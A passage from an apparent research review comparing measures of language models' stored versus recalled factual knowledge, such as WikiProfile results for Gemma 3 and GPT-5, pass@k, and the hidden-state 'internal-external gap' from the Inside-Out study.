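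Missing facts are still the simplest explanation for most of these failures, and WikiProfile doesn't contradict that. In its results, 23% of facts are missing from Gemma 3 27B and 35% from Gemma 3 12B, and its facts come from Wikipedia in general rather than one thinly covered subject. The 95% to 98% figure for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 therefore covers only two very large models and one kind of fact, and it shouldn't be applied to the 7 to 9 billion parameter models in *Inside-Out*.

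*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can make a model reliably state facts that it previously stated only rarely. This works only if the model sometimes gives the right answer, because training can't reward an answer like "Volvo Buses" if the model never produces it.

### Comparing these measures with the internal-external gap

None of the prompt-based comparisons is an internal-external gap, because none uses hidden states to score candidate answers.

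| Comparison | Source of each side | Relation to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| K of a probe and K of the best output score | Hidden states; outputs | This is the gap |
| Stored and recalled facts in WikiProfile | Outputs; outputs | Different, because one prompt adds a passage about the subject |
| pass@k with and without reasoning | Outputs; outputs | Different, but reasoning could strengthen the external score |
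| Hits@k and accuracy | Outputs; outputs | Different, because it ranks single tokens and not answers |
| Checking and producing an answer | Outputs; outputs | Similar to the difference between P(True) and answer likelihood |
| Known and unknown facts in Arabic Wikipedia | Outputs, with a probe on the question | Different, because the probe doesn't score answers |

A large difference between two kinds of output can mean a small internal-external gap. If a model can't produce an answer but checks it perfectly, the best external K is 1 and a probe can't improve on it. For the same reason, the 26% to 34% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored but didn't recall can't be compared directly with the 40% average gap in *Inside-Out*. The first is a share of facts and the second is a relative difference in K, so a closed model could have a high value on one measure and a value near zero on the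 other.
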